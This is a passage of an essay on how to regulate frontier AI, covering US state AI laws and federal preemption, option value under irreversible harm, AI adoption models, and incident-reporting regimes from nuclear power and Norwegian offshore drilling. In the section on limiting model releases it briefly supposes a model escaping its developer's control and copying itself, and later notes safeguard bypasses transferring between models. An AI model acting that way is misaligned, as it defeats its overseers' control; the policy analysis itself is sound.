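Callander and Harstad's remedy is to let the districts experiment and have the central government impose a common policy afterwards. If the districts know that one of their policies will become the national one, each has a reason to try something that others could accept. Preemption, in which federal law displaces state law, can therefore encourage experiments, provided it comes after them.

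Michael Livermore, in *The Perils of Experimentation* (2017), accepts that states learn from one another, but argues that they learn about politics as well as about whether a policy makes people better off. They learn which slogans work, which donors object, and how far a lobby can push before voters notice. Interest groups can use such political knowledge against the public, so more experiments can do harm. California's AI bill SB 1047 might illustrate this political learning. The Carnegie Endowment found that later state bills moved towards transparency and away from liability, partly because of the controversy over SB 1047. Legislators learned what could pass, but because the governor vetoed the bill, they learned nothing about whether liability makes AI safer.

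*The Myth of the Laboratories of Democracy* (Tyler and Gerken, 2022) argues that state legislators often lack the staff, money and motive to invent policies, so networks of interest groups, activists and funders develop most of them. These networks draft proposals, take them from state to state and reward the politicians who adopt them. Three nearly identical laws in less than a year are roughly what one would expect from such a system, though they could also come from legislators reading each other's bills.

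These objections have decent replies. Craig Volden, in *States as Policy Laboratories* (2006), found that states were more likely to copy children's health insurance programmes that had succeeded in covering more poor children. States also kept revising their driver licensing laws for decades. A defender can accept Tyler and Gerken's account, because who drafts a law matters less than whether somebody measures its effects. The reporting and peer review in Sabel and Zeitlin's system also address free-riding, but not interference, because requiring units to report doesn't make them independent.

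### The fight over preemption

Supporters and opponents of state AI laws both use the laboratory argument, but the near-identical frontier laws fit neither side's case well. The Built In guide to state AI regulation calls the states "ad hoc laboratories" whose work may lay the ground for federal law, but on frontier AI they are mostly testing the same rules. In his December 2025 executive order, President Trump warned of "50 discordant" state standards, but the three frontier laws differ little. Thierer also complains of a costly patchwork, which is a better objection to the hundreds of other AI bills, on subjects such as hiring and chatbots. For frontier models, his worry that large states will set the national standard is stronger.

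Some arguments for state AI laws do not depend on comparing states' results. The Daily Herald reported that when Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law, he argued that states had to act because Congress and the president would not.

The executive order set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026), the privacy group EPIC has argued at each step that neither the president nor a federal agency can cancel state laws without Congress. But states may change their laws under pressure even without a court ruling. Colorado replaced its broad 2024 law on AI discrimination in May 2026, while lawsuits by the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI were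 pending. The original law had not yet taken effect, so its effects can't be studied.

The main proposal in Congress has changed form twice. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes the draft as combining a three-year preemption of state laws with federal rules on transparency, incident reporting, whistleblowers and independent verification. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group objected that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

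Callander and Harstad recommend state experiments first and uniformity afterwards, and the draft reversed that order. In the earlier example of Rule A and Rule B, three years without a catastrophe would favour the safer rule by a ratio of only 1.015 to 1, so three years without state variation would lose almost no evidence from catastrophes. The larger loss would be evidence that states can see sooner, such as whether Illinois's auditors find companies breaking their own frameworks, but the draft's own system of independent verification might have produced similar evidence for the whole country.

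In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, which LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists as pending in committee. It would stop states from placing new substantive obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. The state frontier laws cover these same areas, and Illinois's law goes further than the others on audits.

Democrats won the House in November and take control in January 2027. On 19 November, Trahan published a new outline that calls for "floor preemption", under which federal law would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones standing. This would suit cautious experiments better than a uniform rule because it would remove the weakest state rules, whose failures could hurt people elsewhere, and still let states try stricter ones. It would also rule out any comparison with a state below the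 floor, but that comparison would not have been informative anyway, because the same companies operate everywhere.

It is hard to decide which rule is more protective, and Broadband Breakfast notes that it is unclear who would decide. Suppose federal law required incident reports within 72 hours but no audits, while a state required yearly audits and allowed 15 days for reports. Someone would have to judge which rule prevents more harm, and they could not settle it with outcome data. Illinois has partly anticipated this problem by letting companies comply through a federal rule only if its requirements for both incident reports and independent audits are equivalent or stricter.

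## What changes when a mistake cannot be undone?

Better records of AI failures would help only if lawmakers could still act on them. Some failures might leave no chance to do so because the harm would be irreversible, meaning that nobody could repair it, or that repairing it would cost so much that a better rule afterwards would not make up for it. A worldwide epidemic of an engineered virus would be one example. Long before modern AI, people were arguing about how to regulate technologies that could cause irreversible harm, mostly with nuclear power in mind.

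### The dispute over trial and error

Robert Goodin, a political philosopher, argued in *No Moral Nukes* (1980) that trial and error is unsuitable for technologies whose errors society cannot tolerate. Most public policy relies on trial and error because nobody can foresee everything and officials improve their choices by noticing what went wrong.

In *Averting Catastrophe*, Morone and Woodhouse (1988) studied how American regulators handled five dangerous technologies. They explain why trial and error is poorly suited to environmental hazards. A single trial may expose a huge area, or even the whole planet. Some errors are permanent, such as the extinction of a species that a food chain depends on. Evidence can also come too late. Persuasive evidence against the pesticide DDT took about 25 years to accumulate, and farmers kept spraying it in the meantime.

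*Won't we just muddle through, like always?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, applies the most extreme version of this argument to AI. It says that the world usually muddles through by trial and error, but argues that early errors with AI would leave no survivors. One can doubt that forecast and still agree with Goodin, since an error can be intolerable without killing everyone.

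Aaron Wildavsky, a political scientist, took the other side a few days after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. In *Trial Without Error*, a letter to the magazine *American Scientist*, Wildavsky (1979) argued that people who allow only trials with guaranteed results can't try anything new. Engineers make a technology safer by fixing the faults of its early versions, so fewer trials leave more faults in place. Refusing a trial also has dangers. A country without nuclear power must get its energy from another source, so Wildavsky wanted to compare nuclear power with the available alternatives instead of with perfect safety. Contemporary Thinkers' *Aaron Wildavsky* reports a similar argument that if regulators ban a slightly toxic chemical that people have used for decades, its replacement may be one that nobody knows much about.

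The letter distinguishes anticipation (preventing harms) from resilience (being able to recover from them). Wildavsky wanted a balance between the two, and developed the idea in his book *Searching for Safety* (1988). In *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise* (1990), a review of the book, the sociologist Short writes that Wildavsky preferred anticipation only when people can predict a danger well and know what to do about it. Otherwise he favoured resilience.

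Coal smoke has killed far more people per unit of electricity than nuclear accidents have, and those deaths are as permanent as any caused by a reactor. If a slower rollout of AI delays a cure for a disease, the deaths of people waiting for it are also irreversible. So the permanence of a harm is not enough to justify caution. The size of the harm also matters, as does whether the society that suffers it can recover and do better next time.

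But his preference for resilience has a serious weakness. It implies that the less people understand a danger, the more they should rely on recovering from it, which is poor advice if they might not recover. Short raises the possibility that damage to the biosphere is approaching a threshold beyond which there is no recovery. The book also argues that a system stays stable as a whole because its parts take risks and sometimes fail, but this holds only if a failure in one part doesn't bring down the others. Ostrom set the same condition for parallel experiments with fisheries and forests.

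In his letter, Wildavsky said he would want to limit nuclear power if it were about to dominate the energy industry, because a country with varied energy sources could cope if one failed. A handful of companies supply most of the world's frontier AI, so his own reasoning somewhat supports limiting it.

### Caution first, then trials

Morone and Woodhouse asked why decades of living with nuclear reactors, toxic chemicals and genetic engineering had brought Americans some close calls but no catastrophe. They expected to find that regulators had managed these risks badly, and were surprised by how sensible the methods were. Regulators tried to prevent the worst outcomes and to limit the damage if prevention failed. They often assumed the worst while they were uncertain, and tested for dangers instead of waiting for harm. They also prioritized risks and learned from the errors that still occurred.

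Genetic engineering is the clearest case in the book. In the mid-1970s, when biologists began to splice DNA from one organism into another, many people feared that altered bacteria would escape from a laboratory and start an epidemic. Research went ahead under special rules and safeguards. Thousands of experiments caused no known health problems, and most of the fear had gone by the end of the decade.

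Farmers sprayed pesticides before they learned what harm the chemicals did. Soon after the 1870s, beekeepers noticed that their bees were dying. Entomologists put a net over a tree with bees inside and sprayed it as usual, and a high percentage of the bees died. By the 1890s experts were telling farmers not to spray until the blossom was over, and orchardists quickly followed the advice. Arsenic in the soil was harder to deal with. By the 1920s it had built up in some orchards to more than forty times its natural level, and new trees struggled to survive. Old arsenic was still damaging rice crops in parts of the Mississippi Valley when the book came out.

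The netted tree is an almost ideal trial because it produced a result quickly and risked only the bees under the net. The arsenic shows what can happen when harm builds up slowly and stays.

It is harder to say how much credit the regulators deserve. A few decades without a catastrophe can't rule out a fairly high risk, as the rule of three shows, and Morone and Woodhouse concede that the ecosystem had been more forgiving than anyone could reasonably have expected. They also studied only the United States, and the American record excludes the 1984 leak at a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, which killed several thousand people.

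### What waiting is worth

Wildavsky also objected that caution counts the same danger twice. A risk assessment already weighs each outcome by its likelihood and severity, so he thought an official who then decides to "be conservative" is just adding a personal preference.

In 1974, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that when a decision is irreversible and better information is on its way, keeping the choice open has a value of its own. This "option value" is a reason for caution that an ordinary assessment can miss, and it exists even for someone who doesn't mind risk.

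Suppose a new technology is harmless with probability 0.9, in which case it yields a benefit of 10 in each of two periods. Otherwise, using it causes a single loss of 200. A regulator can allow everyone to use it now, wait for one period, or begin with a trial in which one jurisdiction in twenty uses it. Assume the trial reveals whether the technology is harmless, so everyone adopts it in the second period if it is and nobody does if it isn't.

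| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt fully now | 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 200 | −2 |
| Wait, and evidence arrives anyway | 0.9 × 10 | 9 |
| Wait, and no evidence arrives | Never adopt | 0 |
| 5% trial, harm shrinks with the trial | 0.9 × (0.5 + 10) − 0.1 × 10 | 8.45 |
| 5% trial, any use can cause the whole loss | 0.9 × (0.5 + 10) − 0.1 × 200 | −10.55 |

A regulator who waits and learns nothing faces the same odds as before, but with only one period of benefits left. Adopting then would be worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 200 = −11, so the regulator never adopts and gains nothing by waiting.

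A small trial is nearly as good as getting evidence without exposure if the harm shrinks with the size of the trial. But if any use can cause the whole loss, the trial is the worst choice in the table, because it carries the full risk for a twentieth of the first-period benefit. So before choosing a small trial, a regulator needs to know whether evidence would come without exposure, and whether the harm scales with exposure. Brandeis assumed that it does when he wrote that one state could experiment without risk to the others.

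The option value is easier to see if the loss is 150 instead of 200. Adopting now is then worth 18 − 15 = 3, so anyone who ignored learning would approve the technology. But waiting for evidence that arrives even without adoption is still worth 9. This answers Wildavsky's objection, because the regulator in the example is risk-neutral and counts nothing twice.

The same arithmetic limits Goodin's argument. With the loss back at 200 but only a 1 per cent chance of harm, adopting now is worth 17.8 and waiting for free evidence only 9.9. Waiting is better only if the chance of harm is above about 4.8 per cent. This threshold falls as the loss grows, to about 0.05 per cent for a loss of 20,000. Someone who thinks AI could kill billions of people will therefore want to wait even if the chance seems tiny, provided waiting brings evidence.

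Real trials are also less reliable than the one in the example. When a trial can miss the harm, finding none justifies adoption only if the trial had at least a 55 per cent chance of exposing a harmful technology.

Limiting a model's release reduces some harms more than others. If a model gives bad medical advice, releasing it to 5 per cent of users should cause about 5 per cent of the injuries that a full release would. A terrorist who wants help with a virus is a more difficult case, because one user could cause the whole loss. If terrorists were spread at random among the users, a 5 per cent release would still cut both the chance of disaster and the expected loss to a twentieth, but a determined terrorist would try to get into the 5 per cent. If a model escaped its developer's control and copied itself, the damage might depend little on how many people had permission to use it.

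### Two models of how fast to adopt AI

Economists who have modelled the adoption of AI disagree about pace, mainly because they make different assumptions about where the evidence comes from.

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) describes an economy in which each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses, an event the paper calls a disaster. The sectors using it then suffer damage in proportion to how capable it has become, and some of them can't switch back. Society learns by waiting, because each year without a disaster makes people more confident that none is coming, no matter how many sectors have switched.

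In this model a sector should adopt the new technology when:

yearly gain > μ × λ × η × (lasting loss if the sector is stuck with it after a disaster)

Here μ is the current probability that a disaster is coming at all, λ is the yearly rate at which it would arrive, and η is the chance that the sector can't switch back. In the main illustration, μ starts at 20 per cent, λ is 5 per cent (an average wait of 20 years) and η is one-half. By Bayes' rule, 40 years without a disaster would lower μ to about 3 per cent. The least dangerous sectors adopt first, adoption speeds up later, and full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6 per cent a year.

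If the technology improves by 3.8 per cent a year, full adoption should take almost 60 years. Faster progress calls for slower adoption here because a more capable technology does more damage in a disaster, and because fast growth makes the distant future so valuable that a few years' delay sacrifices relatively little. The result reverses in sectors where the damage would be smaller than the output. The 60-year figure shouldn't be taken as a timetable, since it depends heavily on the 4 per cent discount rate, which is only just above the assumed growth rate. Acemoglu and Lensman also advise caution in interpreting their conclusions.

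*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) makes the opposite assumption about learning. In its two-period model, people discover a harm only by using the technology, and greater use makes discovery more likely. If a harm exists, adoption at 30 per cent of the maximum gives a 30 per cent chance of discovering it.

If adoption is reversible, the chance to learn from use is a reason to go faster. Suppose that full use brings a benefit of 1 per period and, if the technology is harmful, damage of 4. A regulator who could learn nothing would allow it only if the chance of harm were below 25 per cent. A regulator who learns from use in the first period can accept up to 40 per cent (ignoring discounting). At that level, the first period has an expected loss of 0.6 (1 − 0.4 × 4 = −0.6). The regulator then continues only if no harm appears,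 so the second period has an expected gain of 0.6 × 1 = 0.6, which offsets the loss.

If adoption is irreversible, learning from use makes optimistic regulators more careful and pessimistic ones bolder. If there were nothing to learn, a regulator who put the chance of harm at 24 per cent would allow full use, and one who faced the same benefit and damage but put the chance at 26 per cent would allow none. When both can learn from use, each does best to start at roughly half of full use. A much more pessimistic regulator still does best not to adopt at all.

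Gans's assumption is probably more realistic for everyday harms. Researchers can't easily learn in a laboratory how a generation of students will respond to chatbots, or how a new algorithm will change behaviour on social media. Acemoglu and Lensman mention learning from early adoption as a subject for future work. Their own assumption suits dangers that researchers can discover before many people use a system.

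Neither model covers the last row of the table, because both make damage proportional to use. Gans focuses mainly on harms with precedents, such as job losses and misinformation, and Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that their treatment of damage may not fit existential risk. Both models also deal with adoption across the economy. A frontier AI system could cause a catastrophe while only its developer's staff were using it, and slower adoption elsewhere would do little to prevent that.

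### An agent that has to try everything

The machine learning paper *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) considers an artificial agent that chooses actions, observes the results and receives rewards. Its designers want a guarantee that, in any computable environment, it will eventually act as well as possible from whatever situation it has reached. The paper proves that an agent with this guarantee will, with probability 1, end up either destroyed or "incapacitated", meaning permanently unable to reach its own destruction.

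The proof depends on exploration, because an action that looks bad might, in some possible environment, lead to higher rewards than any the agent has found. To keep its guarantee in every environment, the agent has to keep trying everything, and if its actions can still lead to destruction, they eventually will. The theorem's one assumption about the true environment, called "No Heaven", is that rewards can't stay close to the maximum forever. Without it, an agent that found such rewards could safely stop exploring. An agent stuck in a trap also meets the guarantee, because it is doing as well as any agent could from there.

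Much research on such agents avoids the problem by assuming that an agent can get from any state to any other, and so can recover from every mistake. Sabel and Zeitlin assume something similar when they rely on each round to correct the errors of the one before.

The theorem suggests that no method of trying out rules can both guarantee that regulators find the best one in every possible world and avoid any risk of catastrophe. But regulators don't need that guarantee, because they can settle for a rule that works well enough and leave the dangerous alternatives untried. The theorem applies to agents that can't exclude any computable environment in advance, whereas regulators know enough biology to reject some trials without running them. The theorem also covers unlimited time and doesn't provide probabilities for the next ten years.

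Cohen and colleagues propose a safer agent, called Mentee, that leaves exploration to a mentor. It hands over control more often when it expects to learn more, and less often over time. In the long run it performs at least as well as the mentor, which is a weaker guarantee than finding the best policy. Regulators of frontier AI have only partial mentors, such as people who have run nuclear plants or high-security biology laboratories, because nobody has experience of safely managing AI systems more capable than today's.

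### Rules can be hard to reverse too

Critics of precaution often stress that a bad rule can also be hard to undo. Thierer (2022), in *The Proper Governance Default for AI*, cites a 2017 Deloitte survey, which found that agencies had never updated 68 per cent of federal regulations and had updated another 17 per cent only once. Contemporary Thinkers attributes to Wildavsky the related worry that if a regulation requires what experts now consider the safest practice, nobody can look for a safer one. Thierer accepts strict precaution for some harms, including catastrophic and irreversible ones, and gives autonomous weapons as an example, but argues that the vast majority of AI is not like that.

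The Deloitte figures don't show how many of the unchanged regulations needed changing, and some may have lasted because they worked. AI laws have not been permanent so far, as the early changes in New York and Colorado show, so lawmakers may be as likely to weaken a rule too early as to keep one too long.

Still, Thierer's concern affects the value of waiting. If the loss is 150, waiting for evidence is worth 9 only if the regulator lifts the ban once the evidence shows that the technology is harmless. If there is a chance k that the ban stays, waiting is worth 9 × (1 − k), so adopting at once, which is worth 3, is better when k is above two-thirds. If the loss is 200, adopting at once is worth −2, so even a permanent ban is better. A ban that expires unless lawmakers renew it would lower k, although lifting a ban restores only future benefits.

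## How do experimentalists answer for disasters that rarely happen?

Waiting for evidence is worthwhile only if some evidence arrives before the disaster. Leading experimentalists expect smaller failures to provide that evidence, so they don't rely only on counting outcomes. In *Minimalism and Experimentalism in the Administrative State*, Sabel and Simon criticise a rival school of regulation for focusing too much on prices and too little on "weak signals" of risk.

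*Regulation under Uncertainty* (Sabel, Herrigel and Kristensen, 2015 draft, published in a journal in 2018) develops this answer most fully. It focuses on cases where a company doesn't know its own risks. Economists usually assume that the company knows them and may hide them, so the regulator's job is to get the information out. General Motors, for example, bought a new type of airbag that worked as its maker intended, but a faulty ignition switch in some cars turned the airbag off just as a crash occurred. GM took a decade to identify the problem.

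### The reporting cycle

When neither side knows the hazards, Sabel and colleagues want the regulator to organise a continuing search for them:

1. Before starting work, a company looks for hazards in its own operation. It submits a plan that states what could go wrong, how it will prevent this, how it will test its defences and how it will record the tests.
2. Once work begins, the company reports any failure that could be a precursor of a catastrophe, even if nobody was hurt.
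3. Investigators trace the failure to its root cause.
4. The regulator or an industry body alerts everyone who might have the same weakness.
5. Those companies correct their current operations, and somebody checks that they have.
6. Designers change the requirements for the next generation of equipment.

Investigators can trace a root cause well beyond the part that failed. If a wire on a crane snaps, an investigator could order a thicker one and stop there. Under Shell's internal system, which Sabel and colleagues admire, investigators also ask how the design process allowed the wrong wire to be used, since the same process may have produced other mistakes.

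*In Search of Robustness*, by Baram, Lindøe and Renn, argues that trial and error is unacceptable for accidents as large as those offshore, and that risk analysis and simulation should replace it. Sabel and colleagues agree that companies should analyse risks in advance, but doubt that any analysis will find them all. The Gulf of Mexico had about 50,000 offshore wells, of which only 41 were high-pressure, high-temperature wells like Macondo, the one that blew out under the Deepwater Horizon rig in 2010. An analyst estimating the blowout rate for such wells could start from 1 in 50,000 or from 1 in 41, which is about 1,200 times higher. The failure records lack the geological details that might settle the choice.

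Plans also lose their effect over time. Massachusetts and 13 other states required factories to plan how they would use and release fewer toxic chemicals. A study that Sabel and colleagues cite found that releases fell by 30 per cent, but only for six years after each law passed. The laws did not make companies keep learning from what happened afterwards.

In Sabel and Zeitlin's peer review, units compare the results of their different approaches. If disasters are rare, nearly every unit has the same result, no disaster, so companies in the cycle compare diagnoses instead. They can diagnose a problem from a single leak, without waiting 4,500 years or finding an unaffected state for comparison. But a diagnosis may be wrong, or right and ignored, and without outcome data either mistake can go unnoticed for years. Diagnoses also help companies decide what to repair more than they help legislators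 judge which of two laws is safer.

### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

Sabel and colleagues use American nuclear power as an early example. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, a presidential commission concluded that meeting the government's rules was not enough and that the industry should set and enforce its own standards of excellence. The utilities responded by founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

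GAO's *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), a report by Congress's auditors, describes how the system worked a decade later. Utilities had to report events such as shutdowns and departures from a plant's technical specifications to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). If an event could happen at other plants, the NRC sent them an information notice. It issued about 90 a year. For more urgent problems, it sent a bulletin, which asked for action and generally required a written reply.

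INPO analysed events and sent its own warnings too. Its reviewers visited each plant about once every 17 months and held it to a higher standard than the legal minimum. INPO had no legal power over the utilities and relied on peer pressure. Its reports were confidential, which probably made plant managers more candid but denied the public access to the findings. About 12 times in two years, the NRC dropped a planned notice because INPO had already warned the industry. GAO recommended that the NRC publish its notices anyway.

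In *Hostages of Each Other*, a history of these reforms, Rees regards them as a surprising success for self-regulation. The title refers to the utilities' belief that an accident at any one plant could ruin them all. After the Deepwater Horizon disaster, another presidential commission suggested INPO as a model for the oil industry, according to the Oil & Gas Journal's *Spill panel seeks overhaul of safety culture, regulation*.

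Nuclear plants became more reliable. The NRC counted about 530 unplanned reactor shutdowns in 1985, and reports that the average number had fallen nearly tenfold by 2007. David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell (1996) explain in *Learning by Accident?* that most of these shutdowns begin with a sudden stop, which puts extreme stress on the equipment and makes a serious accident more likely.

It is much harder to say how much of this improvement came from INPO. *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance*, from the industry's trade association, NEI, credits INPO along with the utilities' safety culture, the NRC and a new approach to regulation. INPO reviewed every American plant, so researchers had no non-members to use as a comparison, whereas the licensing researchers could use states without a law. The utilities also lost money whenever a reactor stopped, so they would have wanted fewer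 shutdowns even without any worry about meltdowns.

Critics doubted that the warnings always led to repairs. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), by the watchdog group POGO, counted 76 high-priority safety improvements that at least 62 plants had still not made. Some were for problems that the NRC had declared resolved as early as 1978. A problem with the emergency sumps had come back four times in the eleven years since the NRC declared it resolved.

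### Two near misses in Norway

Norway's offshore oil industry is the main case in the paper, and it looked like a success. The Petroleum Safety Authority (PSA) told companies how safe their equipment had to be and let them decide how to achieve it. It refused to endorse any particular solution, because companies might then stop looking for better ones. Baram and colleagues call this regime the most innovative of the four they compare. In 1980, 123 people died when the Alexander L. Kielland, a floating rig, capsized. Norway had no other rig disaster in the 35 years before the paper appeared. By the rule of three, that record was still compatible with a yearly risk of disaster as high as about 9 per cent.

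On 28 November 2004, a crew on the Snorre A platform pulled a length of casing out of a well, and the suction drew in gas from the reservoir. According to Meland's *Code red*, a history of the nearby Gullfaks field, gas bubbled up beneath the platform and came dangerously close to an explosive concentration. The crew pumped heavy mud into the well and stopped the blowout after nearly half a day. Statoil, the state-controlled company now called Equinor, ran the platform. Its *Snorre A blowout causes analysed* (2005) reported weaknesses in the company's organisation, management and work processes, and Statoil promised to learn from the incident.

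On 19 May 2010, a month after the Deepwater Horizon exploded, Statoil lost control of a well on its Gullfaks C platform. Earlier warnings included signs of a weakened barrier in spring 2009 and gas entering the well in December and again on 30 April. In the last days before the accident, pressure built up outside the steel casing and nobody acted on it. Production staff had been measuring pressures around the well without telling the drilling team. Then mud leaked out through a hole in the casing, and gas flowed up to the platform. Meland reports that 89 people left while 140 stayed to regain control of the well, which took almost two months to secure.

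Sabel and colleagues write that the outcome would have been catastrophic if a favourable wind had not dispersed the gas. Meland credits the crew and the well's characteristics as well as the wind. Statoil thought a major accident had been fairly unlikely, but the PSA thought that only chance had prevented one.

The PSA found 40 breaches of the rules at Gullfaks C. It also ordered Statoil to commission an independent study of why the measures adopted after Snorre A had not worked as intended (Bud's Offshore Energy, *The Petroleum Safety Authority of Norway has commented on Statoil’s report*, 2010). One of the reasons identified in the study was Statoil's 2007 merger with Norsk Hydro's oil and gas business, which had disrupted communication and weakened leadership.

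Sabel and colleagues conclude that the admired regime had failed to learn from Snorre A, and they hold the regulator partly responsible. The PSA dealt with each operating company separately, although contractors and specialised suppliers did more and more of the work. It set tight deadlines for improvements without helping anyone become capable of making them, so companies rushed through flawed reforms that created new confusion. It also put more effort into modelling risks before drilling than into learning from operations afterwards.

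### Had Norway really failed to learn?

Later events seem to support this conclusion. In October 2016, Statoil lost control of a well on the Troll field while working from the Songa Endurance rig. Seawater shot more than 50 metres up the derrick before the crew closed the well about a minute later. Engineers had changed the drilling programme to save 12 hours, without analysing the risk. Norway's Office of the Auditor General (2019) found that this incident and four others since 2004 shared many underlying causes. After three of these five incidents, in 2010 (on Gullfaks C), 2012 and 2016, the PSA ordered the company to find out why its earlier measures hadn't worked.

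In September 2025, gas and water burst onto another rig on the same field while 114 people were aboard. The trade magazine Offshore reports that the regulator again found deficiencies in planning, risk assessment and communication.

The PSA replied to the auditors that these causes are typical of well control incidents and that an investigation will always find some fault of this kind. Suppose investigators blame poor planning in nine out of ten incidents, wherever they happen. Five unrelated incidents would then all be blamed on poor planning 59 per cent of the time, so a shared cause alone is weak evidence that nobody learned. The PSA also noted that the trend in well control incidents had been favourable between 2004 and 2017. Havtil, as the regulator is now called, counted 34 near misses in 2025 that could have led to a major accident. That number has been stable since 2013, but an indicator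 that weights incidents by how dangerous they were shows a long-term improvement.

So the claim that Norway learned nothing is too strong. The better evidence of failure is that the specific measures adopted after Snorre A did not work on Gullfaks C, as the regulator itself concluded. Statoil had diagnosed its organisational problems in 2005 but had difficulty carrying the remedy from one part of a large company to another.

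### Making companies respond

Sabel and colleagues found the beginnings of a better system in groups that Norway's oil and gas association had set up. One project studied 33 gas and oil leaks between 2008 and 2012. Equipment failure caused 20 per cent of them, while errors by people working on the equipment by hand caused 60 per cent. Most of those errors began before the manual work started, for example when a worker received an out-of-date drawing. The project led to a common guideline and a standard questionnaire for future investigations.

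Another group of managers met every month to analyse recent losses of well control and published detailed cases for others to learn from. But companies could refuse to let their managers attend or hold back information they considered secret. Nobody had to use the questionnaire or respond to a warning.

The remedy is to require companies to report incidents to one another and act on the reports. Norwegian law already required companies to have a safety management system, and Sabel and colleagues think the PSA could interpret this duty to include both. The PSA would then have to supervise how the whole industry learns, as well as how each company behaves. They considered it "an entirely open question" whether this would happen.

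They take some encouragement from new drilling consortia, in which several oil companies shared a rig and passed on what they learned from each well to the next. One went more than a thousand days without an injury that kept anyone off work. But this is rather weak evidence about catastrophes, because the same paper warns that low injury rates can coexist with a high risk of disaster.

The auditors' findings suggest that someone would also need to check whether companies fulfil a duty to respond. At two sites, companies told the PSA in writing that they had corrected breaches when they hadn't. Between 2013 and 2017, the PSA halted operations only once and never imposed a fine. But if it punished companies heavily for what they reported, they would probably report less.

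American aviation has a sensible way round this problem, which Sabel and colleagues also describe. Airline employees who report their own departures from procedure can expect lenient treatment. A committee with members from the airline, the union and the Federal Aviation Administration then agrees on a correction. If they can't agree, the government's representative decides, so the airline can't simply ignore the report.

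### Would it work among AI developers?

Frontier AI developers, like the utilities, have some interest in preventing each other's disasters. If one company's model helped terrorists make a virus, governments would probably impose strict rules on all of them. But American utilities in the 1980s mostly sold electricity in their own territories, so they lost little by helping each other. AI developers compete for the same customers, and a company that stops to fix a problem may fall behind one that doesn't. Sabel and colleagues observe that large, capable companies often prefer to build their own reporting systems rather than reveal their methods to competitors.

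The leading AI models are all large neural networks, which makes them similar enough for some lessons to transfer. For example, a trick that gets past one model's safeguards may work on another. But when Sabel and colleagues wrote, almost all American reactors dated from before 1974, so a lesson about a valve could stay useful for decades, whereas a lesson about one AI model may be out of date within months. Investigators may also be unable to explain why a network behaved as it did. They should find it easier to identify organisational causes, such as an ignored alert or a skipped test, and the Norwegian leaks suggest that these could account for a large share of failures.

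Candour is harder to secure. The yearly, anonymised summaries that California, New York and Illinois are to publish will be too slow and vague to alert anyone. A body like INPO could circulate details faster and in confidence, but outsiders would have to trust it, which is a lot to ask if they bear most of the risk.

AI regulators also have less power to compel a response. The NRC can suspend or revoke a plant's licence, whereas the state AI laws rely on fines that are small relative to the size of the AI companies. The EU has stronger powers but may not use them, since Norway's regulator could stop production and seldom did.

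Timing may be the greatest difficulty. The nuclear industry created INPO after the meltdown at Three Mile Island, and Britain began to require detailed safety plans for offshore installations after 167 people died on the Piper Alpha platform in 1988. Sabel and colleagues concede that reporting systems often advance only after further catastrophes. Three Mile Island ruined a reactor but caused no immediate deaths, so the nuclear industry could learn from a relatively mild disaster. AI developers can't count on their first disaster being so mild, so they would have to build a reporting system when they had only near misses to report.

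## When can a leading indicator replace the outcome it is meant to predict?

A reporting system gives regulators little to study until something goes wrong. Leading indicators are available sooner, because an inspector can count overdue repairs or unread security alerts on an ordinary day. If such counts reliably predicted catastrophes, jurisdictions could compare their AI rules by how the counts changed, instead of waiting centuries for outcomes.

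Medical researchers have probably thought hardest about when an indicator can safely replace an outcome. They often want to know whether a drug prevents deaths without waiting for enough patients to die, so they measure a surrogate, which is something that changes sooner, such as blood pressure.

### Two conditions for a surrogate

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a definition that later researchers still start from. *Informed decision‐making*, a review of the statistical methods, gives it in full. Put simply, a test of whether a treatment changes the surrogate must also be a valid test of whether it changes the outcome. This depends mainly on two conditions:

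1. The surrogate predicts the outcome. For example, people with high blood pressure have more strokes.
2. The treatment's whole effect on the outcome passes through the surrogate. Among people with the same blood pressure, those who took the drug and those who didn't should have the same risk of a stroke.

In symbols, where the vertical bar means "given", the second condition is roughly:

P(outcome | surrogate, treatment) = P(outcome | surrogate)

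A surrogate that predicts the outcome can still be misleading about a treatment, because the treatment may have other effects. Suppose that 10 per cent of patients with some warning sign die within a year, compared with 4 per cent of patients without it. A drug removes the sign in everyone who takes it. If the sign causes the extra deaths and the drug does nothing else, deaths should fall to 4 per cent. But if the drug also damages the heart and kills another 8 per cent, deaths rise to 12 per cent, even though check-ups show that the sign has gone in every patient.

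Few surrogates can meet the second condition. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls it probably unrealistic, and *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)*, a guide for people planning trials, describes Prentice's criteria as conceptually important but of limited practical use.

Even a surrogate that seems to meet the criteria can mislead. *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* explains that some other factor may cause both the surrogate and the outcome. A treatment can then improve a surrogate that normally accompanies good outcomes and still make the outcomes worse, which statisticians call the surrogate paradox. Researchers can guard against this by checking across many trials whether the treatments that changed the surrogate most also changed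 the outcome most, but only if those trials recorded the outcome.

### The heart drugs that removed a warning sign

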